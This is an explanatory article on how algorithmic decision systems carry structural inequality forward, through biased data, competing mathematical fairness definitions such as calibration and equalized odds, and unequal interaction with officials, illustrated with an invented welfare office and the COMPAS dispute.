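# How algorithmic decisions reproduce structural inequality through data, fairness definitions and interaction

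## Algorithmic decisions and three ways inequality enters them

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that rests wholly or partly on a computed score, ranking or recommendation. Judges in parts of the United States see a risk score before they decide on bail, lenders price mortgages by the predicted risk of default, and welfare agencies rank claimants to choose whose claims to check. Some of these systems apply one cut-off to one number. Others use machine learning, in which software fits a formula to thousands of past cases. An official often makes the final decision, but sometimes the output takes effect automatically.

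Institutions have decent reasons to want algorithmic systems, since human deciders are biased and inconsistent too, and a well-built score may treat people more evenly than the officials it assists. But records of past arrests, debts and benefit claims come from societies in which some groups have had less money, worse housing and more attention from the police, and a formula fitted to those records can carry these differences into later decisions. These differences reflect structural inequality, which means lasting differences between social groups in resources and chances that institutions and rules keep up even where nobody intends to discriminate.

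### An invented welfare office

Suppose a town office pays a monthly wage top-up to 10,000 low-income households and has enough staff to check 2,000 of them for fraud each year. Of the 10,000 households, 8,000 are long-settled families and 2,000 are families of recent immigrants. The office and its numbers are invented, but real agencies have built similar systems.

The office first has to choose what to predict. It wants to predict fraud, but fraud requires intent, which nobody has recorded. The files do have a field that investigators fill in when they find that a household received over €500 too much, so the office uses this field as the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, because it does not distinguish overpayments caused by a lie from those caused by a late payslip or a mistake by the office.

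The office's data on each past case include the household's size, its postcode and the number of times its income changed in the year. The office knows the label only for households it investigated, and for years it has sent investigators mainly to two housing estates, because neighbours there phoned in tips. Overpayments elsewhere could continue unnoticed.

The software looks for combinations of these inputs that went with past overpayments and gives every current household a score, which is its estimated probability of overpayment. Changes of income affect the score most. The top-up depends on the month's earnings, so a household whose working hours vary has to report every change, and each report is another chance of a mistake. An address on either estate also raises the score.

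A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which a household goes on the list for checking. The manager sets it so that the list has 2,000 names. This staffing decision also determines how many households without an overpayment the office will check for each overpayment it finds. That number depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, so where overpayments are rare, most checks find nothing.

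The list goes to a caseworker, who sees the score next to the file. She can phone the family, open an investigation or drop the matter, and she may find the same score more alarming beside a foreign surname. An investigation stops the payments for six weeks, and the claimant gets a letter asking for a year of payslips within ten days. Someone with one employer and a good command of the official language can answer it in an evening, but someone who has worked through five temp agencies may well miss the deadline. The office then records the undocumented months as an overpayment, and that entry goes into the training data for next year's model.

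### Bias, discrimination and structural inequality

People who object to an office like this may have different faults in mind. Statistical bias is a systematic error of measurement or prediction, such as scores that are too high for two estates because investigators looked hardest there. Discrimination is worse treatment, or worse effects, because of group membership, as when a caseworker reacts to a surname. Structural inequality concerns the earlier causes, such as why immigrant families in this town have the jobs with irregular hours.

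The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the standard account of how harm can arise without a culprit. Her best-known example, retold in the Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), is Sandy, a single mother of two on the verge of homelessness. The landlords and estate agents Sandy dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently, but the ordinary working of a housing market from which other people profited put her at risk. Young held that structural injustice "is distinct from wrongs traceable to specific individual actions or policies" (quoted in a University at Buffalo reading guide to her *Responsibility for Justice*). In her view, it exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities. Young's *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014) extends injustice beyond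 who gets what to include decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture.

Some philosophers would call Sandy's position a misfortune and want further reasons before calling it an injustice. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because structural *inequality* is a descriptive term. We can show that a lasting gap exists and what sustains it without first agreeing on who has been wronged.

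The sociologist Charles Tilly explains what sustains structural inequality better than Young does. In *Past and Future Inequalities* (2001), Tilly named two basic mechanisms. Exploitation occurs when people who control a resource enlist the work of others and keep from them part of the value it adds. Opportunity hoarding occurs when an in-group reserves the use of a resource for its own members. Both become easier to sustain when they line up with an existing division, such as that between men and women or citizens and foreigners. Tilly's *Durable Inequality* (1998) has the same thesis, that unequal categories last because they solve organisational problems and people on both sides come to depend on the solution.

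Grusky, in *Book Review of Durable Inequality (by Charles Tilly)*, admired the book but thought "opportunity hoarding" was largely a new name for what older sociologists had called closure. He also doubted Tilly's account of exploitation, because if many firms find it profitable to hire from subordinate groups, their demand should push those groups' wages back up. The hoarding mechanism is better supported, and the example of the invented town relies only on it. People hear about jobs through segregated networks, and managers rely on these networks because they cost nothing. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* cites an observational study of American firms by the sociologist Ted Mouw. In predominantly white firms, the probability of a Black hire was nearly 75 percent lower through employee referrals than through newspaper advertisements, after controlling for city, occupation,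 firm size and residential segregation.

In a repaired version of the example, the office draws a random sample of households, checks each one thoroughly and trains the model on the results, so that the labels match actual overpayments. It drops postcode from the model and hides surnames from caseworkers, who all follow the same script. In the sample, 4 percent of households with steady working hours and 12 percent of those with irregular hours are overpaid, regardless of origin. The model therefore gives the two groups scores of 4 and 12, and the manager sets the threshold at 10.

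| | Settled households | Immigrant households |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| With irregular hours | 800 | 1,200 |
| Overpaid (base rate) | 384 (4.8%) | 176 (8.8%) |
| On the list for checking | 800 (10%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| On the list but not overpaid | 704 | 1,056 |

The scores are accurate, and households with the same hours get the same treatment. But because jobs are divided unequally, a fifth of the claimants undergo three fifths of the checks. More than a thousand immigrant families who owe nothing go six weeks without the payment, and some will fall behind on rent.

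Many lawyers would still call this discrimination. Whether it is depends largely on what "because of" means, since in the repaired office the burden follows working hours, which in turn follow group membership. Discrimination law calls a disproportionate adverse effect on a group disparate impact, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that a model correctly trained on representative data can still produce it because of inequalities embedded in society. *A broader view of discrimination* treats direct and indirect discrimination as the ends of a spectrum. Its main illustration is a 2018 study of Uber, written partly by the company's staff, in which women drivers earned 7 percent less per active hour than men, although the algorithm that assigned trips ignored gender. The study attributed the gap to where people drove, how fast they drove and how much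 experience they had, and found no discrimination by customers or by the algorithm. *A broader view of discrimination* accepts the figures but disputes this interpretation. It points out that women drove less in areas that were lucrative but less safe, and that they left the platform far more often, perhaps because of harassment, which the study did not examine.

So whether a system "discriminates" can depend on the definition, but the gap and its mechanism do not. It therefore helps to keep the narrow sense of discrimination and use a separate term for gaps that arise in other ways. Zhang and Hosoi (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*. They ask why gaps in wealth and home ownership between Black and white Americans remain even though American law prohibits discrimination in lending, housing and employment. They point to past harm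 that nobody has repaired and present structures that work against the same groups, though differing preferences or unconscious prejudice might also explain some of the gaps. They conclude that decision systems can preserve inequality without being biased or discriminatory in the traditional sense. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, makes the same point with an example similar to Sandy's, in which a technology company's growth has priced a woman called Mandy out of her city's rental market. A lending algorithm that meets a fairness test grants her the maximum loan, but the loan does not lower rents and probably leaves her with a debt she cannot pay off.

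### The three pathways

Inequality can enter or grow in algorithmic decisions by three routes, which will be called pathways from here on.

*Biased data* is the most familiar of the three. In the original office, the bias comes from the label, which does not separate honest mistakes from fraud, and from the years of visits to two estates. The term has to cover more than statistical bias, because the repaired office's data are accurate but still describe a town where one group has the worse jobs.

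*Fairness formalisation* means turning fairness into a mathematical condition that engineers can use to test or train a model. It enters the case when the office decides what counts as a fair model. The repaired model passes if the condition is that households with the same score prove to be overpaid equally often in both groups, but it fails badly if households owing nothing must run the same risk of a check, because that risk is about 9 percent for settled families and 58 percent for immigrant ones. Whichever condition the office adopts, it will monitor one kind of gap and can overlook the other.

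*Unequal interaction* covers differences between groups in how officials use scores about them, in how they can respond to or contest decisions, and in how past decisions shape later ones. The surname, the ten-day deadline and the entry that feeds next year's model all belong here. Tilly, writing about inequality in general, thought it arises more often as in a conversation than as in a queue. In a conversation, the parties bring unequal means to an exchange, and earlier exchanges affect the next one. In a queue, which is how he thought most people picture inequality, individuals pass a checkpoint one at a time and a monitor scans them and sends them down different channels. He considered the queue a special case that needs a good deal of organisation. Both images fit this pathway, because a scoring system is very close to a pure queue, while the letters, phone calls and appeals around it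 are still conversation.

This division follows *Social impacts of algorithmic decision-making* (Gerdon, Bach and colleagues, 2022), a review that ends with nearly the same three headings: data that may be biased, formalisations of fairness that may not suit their context, and settings of interaction in which disadvantages accumulate. Other classifications exist. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into preexisting, technical and emergent kinds, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* distinguishes faults in building a model, faults in the sample, and social biases that a sound sample reproduces. The pathways also overlap, as when the missed deadline, which began as unequal interaction, becomes biased data twelve months later.

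### Where and how researchers can look

Gerdon and colleagues wrote mainly for social scientists, to show them where their skills apply in such a system. They adapted a model of big-data processing by the sociologist Johannes Weyer and colleagues, and divided the process into three steps.

Inequality can enter algorithmic decisions at three steps, the first of which is data generation. Survey researchers have long dealt with samples that miss part of a population and questions that measure the wrong thing, and they can apply their methods of weighting and error correction to training data. The second step is data preparation and analysis, where developers choose variables and fairness measures. Social scientists can say which groups a given setting puts at risk, and can ask the people affected what they consider fair. The last step is implementation, which includes how officials follow or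 override a recommendation, how claimants change their behaviour, and how thousands of single decisions add up across a population. Researchers can explore that cumulative effect by simulation. Gerdon and Kreuter (2023), in *A social science agenda for studying the impacts of algorithmic decision-making*, also ask whether the system does better or worse than the same officials would without it, a comparison that critics and vendors both tend to skip.

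No single method can detect all of this. An experiment on Uber that varied only the driver's name could show whether riders cancel on women, but it could not have revealed the effect of experience. Economists studying how long an inequality lasts cannot run an experiment, so they have to find a case where historical events affected some places and not others almost at random. Felipe Valencia Caicedo did this with Jesuit missions in South America that closed in 1767–68. Some 250 years later, literacy rates are still 10 to 15 percent higher in areas nearer to a former mission.

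| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Example in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | What follows if the assumptions hold? | Can one threshold meet both fairness conditions when base rates differ? |
| Laboratory or field experiment | Does changing one thing at random change what people do? | Do caseworkers react differently to the same score under another surname? |
| Natural experiment | What did a real system change, where a rule or an accident separated similar people? | Did rent arrears rise in districts that got the system a year early? |
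| Audit of a deployed system | Do scores, errors or selection rates differ between groups? | What share of each group goes on the list, and how many of them owe nothing? |
| Fieldwork and surveys | How do officials and claimants understand, use and resist the scores? | Why do some families never answer the letter? |
| Case report | What happened in one place, and in what order? | How did a wrongly booked overpayment end in an eviction? |

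## Theory of how data carry inequality into predictions

Collecting more data, a common response when a model treats one group worse than another, fixes only some of the problems that developers call "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, contrast two invented projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of female patients and the model improves. Her colleague is training a model on people's ratings of job candidates and finds that women score low. Adding more women does not help, because the raters had marked women down and the new records come with the same kind of rating.

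### A record that misses more in one group

Institutions often want to predict things that nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such a thing a construct, a term from social science, and treat the recorded number as a measurement of it that may be wrong. Even height can be measured inaccurately. Errors from a good ruler fall on both sides of the true height, so the average of many measurements approaches it. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, and averaging does not remove that difference.

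Label bias is a systematic difference between the outcome a model learns to predict and the outcome of interest. It carries inequality into predictions when the difference is larger for one group than for another. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition omits crimes that led to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

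Some invented numbers show the effect. Groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and in both groups 2,000 people, or 20 percent, commit one offence a year. The police patrol more heavily where group B lives, so they record 60 percent of its offences but only 30 percent of group A's. Leaving false arrests aside,

recorded rate = offence rate × share of offences recorded,

which gives 20% × 0.3 = 6% for group A and 20% × 0.6 = 12% for group B. A model that predicts the records perfectly will therefore rate group B twice as risky, although the two groups behave identically. If the police recorded 45 percent of offences in both groups, both rates would be 9 percent. The model would then understate everybody's risk, but the comparison between the groups would be right.

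More data of the same kind would not correct the recorded rate. With 10,000 people in group A, chance could move it by about half a percentage point either way. With a million people, that margin shrinks to a twentieth of a point, but the recorded rate is still around 6 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag (2019) write more generally that purely random errors average out with enough data, whereas proxies often go wrong in different ways for different groups.

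Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem either, because developers usually check the model's predictions against a held-back part of the same data, which has the same gaps. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing the model with a rival product can be falsely reassuring, because if both use arrests to measure crime, their scores will tend to agree.

The label a model learns to predict is sometimes an earlier decision. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) describes an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may reject such applicants too, since the decisions are its only standard of a good candidate.

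### Missing outcomes and missing facts

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an institution's past decisions determine whose outcomes it can see. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and the invented welfare office knew about overpayments only in the households it had investigated. The recorded outcomes may be accurate, but they come from an unrepresentative set of people.

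The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people without payslips apply for loans and 700 of them would repay. Loan officers accept 200 whom they know to be reliable, and 180 repay. The repayment rate for applicants without payslips is then 90 percent in the bank's data, although the true rate is 70 percent, and the data do not record that the officers knew the borrowers. A model fitted to these loans will overestimate how likely such applicants are to repay. But if the officers had refused everyone from a certain district, the model would have no outcomes from there and would have to extrapolate from other places. If an analyst filled the gap by coding refusals as defaults, the officers' past judgments would become the labels for those applicants.

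Granting more loans in the same way would repeat the pattern. To break it, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, which costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. Medical data have a similar gap where doctors test only the patients who seem seriously ill.

Under-representation, where a dataset contains too few members of a group, is easier to repair. ImageNet contains 1.2 million labelled images that many developers have used to train software to recognise objects. About 45 percent of the images came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a model trained on them was markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. A proportional sample can still contain too few members of a small group, such as pregnant people if they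 make up 5 percent of adults under 40. The shortage matters most when the small group follows a different pattern from the majority. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from the many younger ones who also do well. A model fitted to the whole workforce will give most weight to the younger employees' credentials.

A group can also be present in large numbers with little information about each member. *Algorithmic exclusion* (2023) starts from a standard equation of social science,

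Y = Xβ + ε,

where Y is the outcome, X the facts about a person, β the weights estimated from other people and ε the error. Much of the worry about algorithmic bias has concerned β, but a prediction can also fail because X is missing. The paper presents some initial evidence that these gaps, too, reflect existing inequality.

Sparse records can exclude people even when predictions are right on average. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying, and in one group half the applicants have a 95 percent chance and half have a 75 percent chance. With full credit files, the lender would approve the applicants with a 95 percent chance. With nearly empty files, it can only assign everyone the group's average of 85 percent, so it approves nobody. Collecting more data on each person would help, but it costs money. Barocas and Selbst note that employers may keep relying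 on the reputation of an applicant's college, partly because that information is free.

### People whom public agencies watch closely

Someone with little credit history may have an extensive welfare record. Officials record their dealings with a family that claims benefits, rents public housing and uses a public clinic, so it accumulates more such entries than a family that pays for everything privately, regardless of what happens in either home. Suppose each agency has a 10 percent chance of recording any given lapse, such as a missed appointment or a child's absence from school. The chance that the lapse is recorded is then 10 percent for a family in contact with one agency and 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, for a family in contact with six agencies that act independently.

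Suresh and Guttag describe the same effect among factory workers. If managers monitor one site more strictly than the others, they will count more mistakes there, and the higher count may seem to justify more monitoring. Over-surveillance can distort a model's inputs as well as its label. A model that uses the number of past contacts with public agencies may treat the use of a service as a sign of danger.

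Data that are recorded frequently can also be inaccurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The system measured earnings over a month that began when the person made the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would then lose benefit, a kind of error that affects only people who have to claim.

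### Proxies that survive the removal of race or sex

Developers can delete race and sex from the inputs, but other inputs often contain the same information. In the United States, for example, race and zip code are still strongly correlated. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) trace this correlation to redlining, the practice of drawing housing districts by the race of their residents, which channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) calls facts that duplicate a forbidden input "redundant encodings".

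Inputs that are each a weak stand-in for group membership can be a strong one together. If ten yes-or-no facts are each true of 60 percent of group B and 40 percent of group A, any one of them is little help in guessing someone's group. But a member of group B is 1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5² = 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as likely as a member of group A to have eight yeses and two noes, provided the facts are independent of each other. Facts in real datasets overlap, which weakens the effect, but there may be hundreds of them.

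Software can end up using race without searching for it, because it gives weight to whatever predicts the label. If police record more offences in one group, anything correlated with membership of that group will predict recorded offences. In the worked example, suppose the developer deletes the group variable but keeps the postcode, and that 90 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A live in the east of town. If the police record offences by group as before, the recorded rate is 11.4 percent in the east and 6.6 percent in the west. Members of group B then score 10.9 on average and members of group A 7.1, so almost two thirds of the original six-point gap remains.

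Some proxies are harder to judge because they also predict an outcome relevant to the decision. Evolv, a company that estimated which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It left distance out because distance from work can correlate with race in segregated cities. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how strong such a correlation must be to be worrying, or how relevant an input must be to justify using it anyway.

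### How an extra input can make predictions worse

Giving a model more inputs can make its predictions worse when the label is biased, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The usual advice is to include every available input, on the theory that useful ones improve the predictions and useless ones do no harm. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, she has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. She is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests will use her address to raise her score when it should lower it.

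Extending the worked example shows this. Suppose all of group A lives in the north and all of group B lives in the south. Half of those who offend in one year offend again the next. Of those who do not offend in the first year, 12.5 percent offend in the second, which keeps the overall rate at 20 percent. The table covers only people with a clean record after the first year.

| | North (30% recorded) | South (60% recorded) |
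|---|---|---|
| People with a clean record | 9,400 | 8,800 |
| Offenders among them whom the police missed | 1,400 | 800 |
| Will offend next year | 1,700 (18.1%) | 1,400 (15.9%) |
| Will have an offence on record next year | 510 (5.4%) | 840 (9.5%) |

A model that uses only the past record gives all these people the same score, 7.4 percent. Adding neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of records, but it then scores southerners at 9.5 percent and northerners at 5.4 percent, although the southerners are less likely to offend.

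Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general formula. Adding an input changes the model's average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

V − 2C.

V is the variation that the new input adds to the scores of people who are alike on the other inputs. C is the covariance between those people's scores and their true outcomes, so it is positive if people with higher scores tend to have higher outcomes. When C is zero or negative, the new input makes the predictions worse. The formula implies that a small positive C is not enough either, since the new input improves the predictions only if C exceeds half of V.

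In the simplest case, developers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the record and with the truth have opposite signs. They can calculate its correlation with the record but usually have to make an assumption about its correlation with the truth. The usual advice still holds if the record differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The rearrest data were real, but the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions because nobody can observe all of it. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and the model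 with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Whether a risk score should include location therefore depends on an assumption about offending that researchers cannot test with arrest data.

Health data offered a firmer test, because they include a measure of actual illness. The researchers used a synthetic copy of patient records from a well-known audit of an algorithm that had treated health spending as health need. They trained two models to predict spending, one with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

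### When the difference is real

A sceptic may answer that a model with a higher score for group B is only reporting a real difference. Sometimes this is right. The recorded rates of 6 and 12 percent could have come about in quite different ways:

| | Offence rate, A and B | Share recorded, A and B | Recorded rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recording differs | 20% and 20% | 30% and 60% | 6% and 12% |
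| Only behaviour differs | 10% and 20% | 60% and 60% | 6% and 12% |
| Both differ | 15% and 24% | 40% and 50% | 6% and 12% |

Nobody can distinguish these cases using the records alone, so people rely on an assumption. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts two such assumptions. The first, WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get"), is that the data fairly reflect people's true characteristics. The second is that the groups are equal in those characteristics, so a gap in the data may come from faulty measurement.

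Evidence from outside the records is better, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that used it. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues estimated from surveys and direct observation who was delivering drugs. They found that because police were concentrated in certain areas, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did. Cai and colleagues measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they allowed for actual speeding. These studies are good evidence that drug delivery and speeding are recorded unevenly, but they don't show whether the same is true of murder, which the police are much more likely to hear about.

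Even a real difference may have an unjust origin. Suresh and Guttag observe that a perfect count of crimes might still reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. They call this historical bias, and it arises even with flawless measurement and sampling. The repaired welfare office had the same problem, since its model correctly predicted more overpayments among people with irregular hours.

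*Bias does not equal bias* builds a typology on this distinction. If structural inequality makes the data inaccurate, people can in theory correct them. If the data accurately describe an unequal society, the remedy has to be political and may include banning the system. The paper's main case is a model that the Austrian employment service planned to use to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The model deducted points for being a woman, and people with the lowest scores would have lost access to some support. If employers do prefer men, the deduction is accurate and better data would not remove it, but the service could still decide to give people with poor chances more help instead of less.

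American employment law is better suited to addressing discrimination that comes from inaccurate records than discrimination that comes from accurate ones. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that do so because they are "too good". An employer may struggle to defend a faulty model but can often defend an accurate one that predicts a job-relevant trait. In their longer article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they conclude that efforts to remove prejudice and bias will not be enough without re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

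| Fault in the data | Remedy that suits it | Remedy that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Measure the true outcome, at least in a sample, or choose a closer label | More records of the same kind |
| Selective labels | Observe outcomes for a random share of the people normally left out | More cases chosen in the old way |
| Under-representation | Collect more cases from the missing group | A different label |
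| Thin records | Collect more facts about each person | More people with equally thin files |
| Over-surveillance | Use inputs that officials collect equally for everyone | More databases from the same agencies |
| Proxies for race or sex | Repair the label, then decide whether the input is relevant enough to keep | Deleting only race or sex |
| True record of an unjust situation | Change the situation or the use of the score, or do without the score | More accurate data |

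To choose between these remedies, developers need to know how the data were created. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* are that people who document a dataset should state who chose its labels and how they produced them, and flag labels based on proxies or individual discretion.

Even when records are accurate, Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might over-sample or under-sample some cases so that the training data describe a less unequal population than the real one. This can be sensible where a model would otherwise repeat a stereotype. But in a lending model, it could lead to loans for people whose low wages still make repayment unlikely. Tang and colleagues would rather not use zip codes as a proxy for conditions such as air quality or school funding, which a government can improve, and would measure those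 conditions directly.

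## Mathematical results on competing definitions of fairness

Accurate data alone do not determine whether a scoring system is fair. After the welfare office's system was repaired, its scores were equally reliable for both groups, but immigrant families who owed nothing were far more likely to be checked than settled families who owed nothing. Computer scientists have defined both comparisons, and several others, as formal conditions and proved that a single system can rarely meet them all.

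### Six conditions for one lender

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose risk score is above a threshold. For each applicant, A is the group, X the other facts on file and R the score. Y is 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if she would repay. Ŷ is the lender's decision, 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the lender refuses a member of group a.

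*Leaving out group membership* requires the lender to compute the score from the other facts alone:

R = f(X).

This is easy to check, but it achieves little if X contains proxies, and it can make scores misleading. Broward County in Florida used one COMPAS scale for both sexes, although the developer sold a separate one for women. Among people rated high risk there, 61 percent of men but only 48 percent of women reoffended within two years.

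*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical parity, would make the lender refuse the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

An auditor can test whether selection rates are equal without knowing who would have repaid, which helps to explain why many legal frameworks use this test, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). American employment guidance uses a looser version, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A value below 0.8 is a warning sign. The weakness of comparing selection rates is that it ignores who is selected within each group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people it hires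 carelessly perform worse, which gives their group a bad record.

*Equal error rates*, or equalized odds, take the true outcome into account:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b).

The first line concerns the false positive rate (FPR), which here is the share of good payers the lender refuses. The second concerns the false negative rate (FNR), the share of defaulters who get a loan. A court following the same rule would have to detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group.

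*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) for every score r.

Calibration requires that if a tenth of the white applicants with a certain score default, a tenth of the Black applicants with that score do too. Otherwise the lender has a reason to treat equal scores differently by race. Ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model, with no fairness constraint, to predict income from census data, and it was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A vendor can therefore advertise a calibrated score without having done anything about fairness. Predictive parity, the corresponding condition for yes-or-no decisions, requires that the same share of the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted.

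*Individual fairness*, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares people instead of groups. Similar applicants must get similar treatment:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are two applicants' files, f gives each applicant's probability of refusal, and d measures how much the applicants differ in ways that matter for a loan. Someone has to supply d, which means deciding whether two people with the same income but different postcodes are alike.

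*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether the lender would have made the same decision had the applicant belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ(b) is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group b, after changing every fact in her file that would have been different as a result. To calculate it, the lender needs a causal model of how group membership affects schooling, address and income. Two analysts with different causal models can disagree about whether the same refusal was fair.

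### The arithmetic that links the error rates

The main mathematical results concern the group conditions, and much of the conflict between them follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the system flags, or 1 − FNR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Then

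correctly flagged people = p × N × TPR

wrongly flagged people = (1 − p) × N × FPR.

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whether a judge or a computer makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a system might have a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in both.

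| | High-rate group | Low-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (60% of them correctly) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system flags the same share of people with the outcome in each group. But a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the group where the outcome is more common as in the other.

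### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that a risk score with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups when base rates differ. If base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups, so the conflict disappears. It also disappears with perfect prediction, because PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. A system that misses some cases could also qualify if it never wrongly flags anyone, but few real systems produce no false positives.

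Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave the different proof needed for scores on a scale. They required each score to equal the share of people receiving it who have the outcome, separately in each group. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average score among people without it.

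The argument takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it. Because the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

For a base rate of 50 percent this gives x = 1 − y, and for 20 percent it gives x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions, including the useless one in which everybody gets the same score.

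*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that, when base rates differ between groups, any two of these three criteria are incompatible: equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration.

The proofs leave one loophole because they apply calibration and equal error rates to the same object. A court can keep a calibrated score and equalise the error rates of its decisions by setting a different threshold for each group. Some defendants with identical scores would then be released or jailed depending on their race.

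### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of a public argument. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It began with two arrests in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man caught shoplifting, who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

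Two cases prove little, so ProPublica's reporters assembled a large sample, which they describe in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

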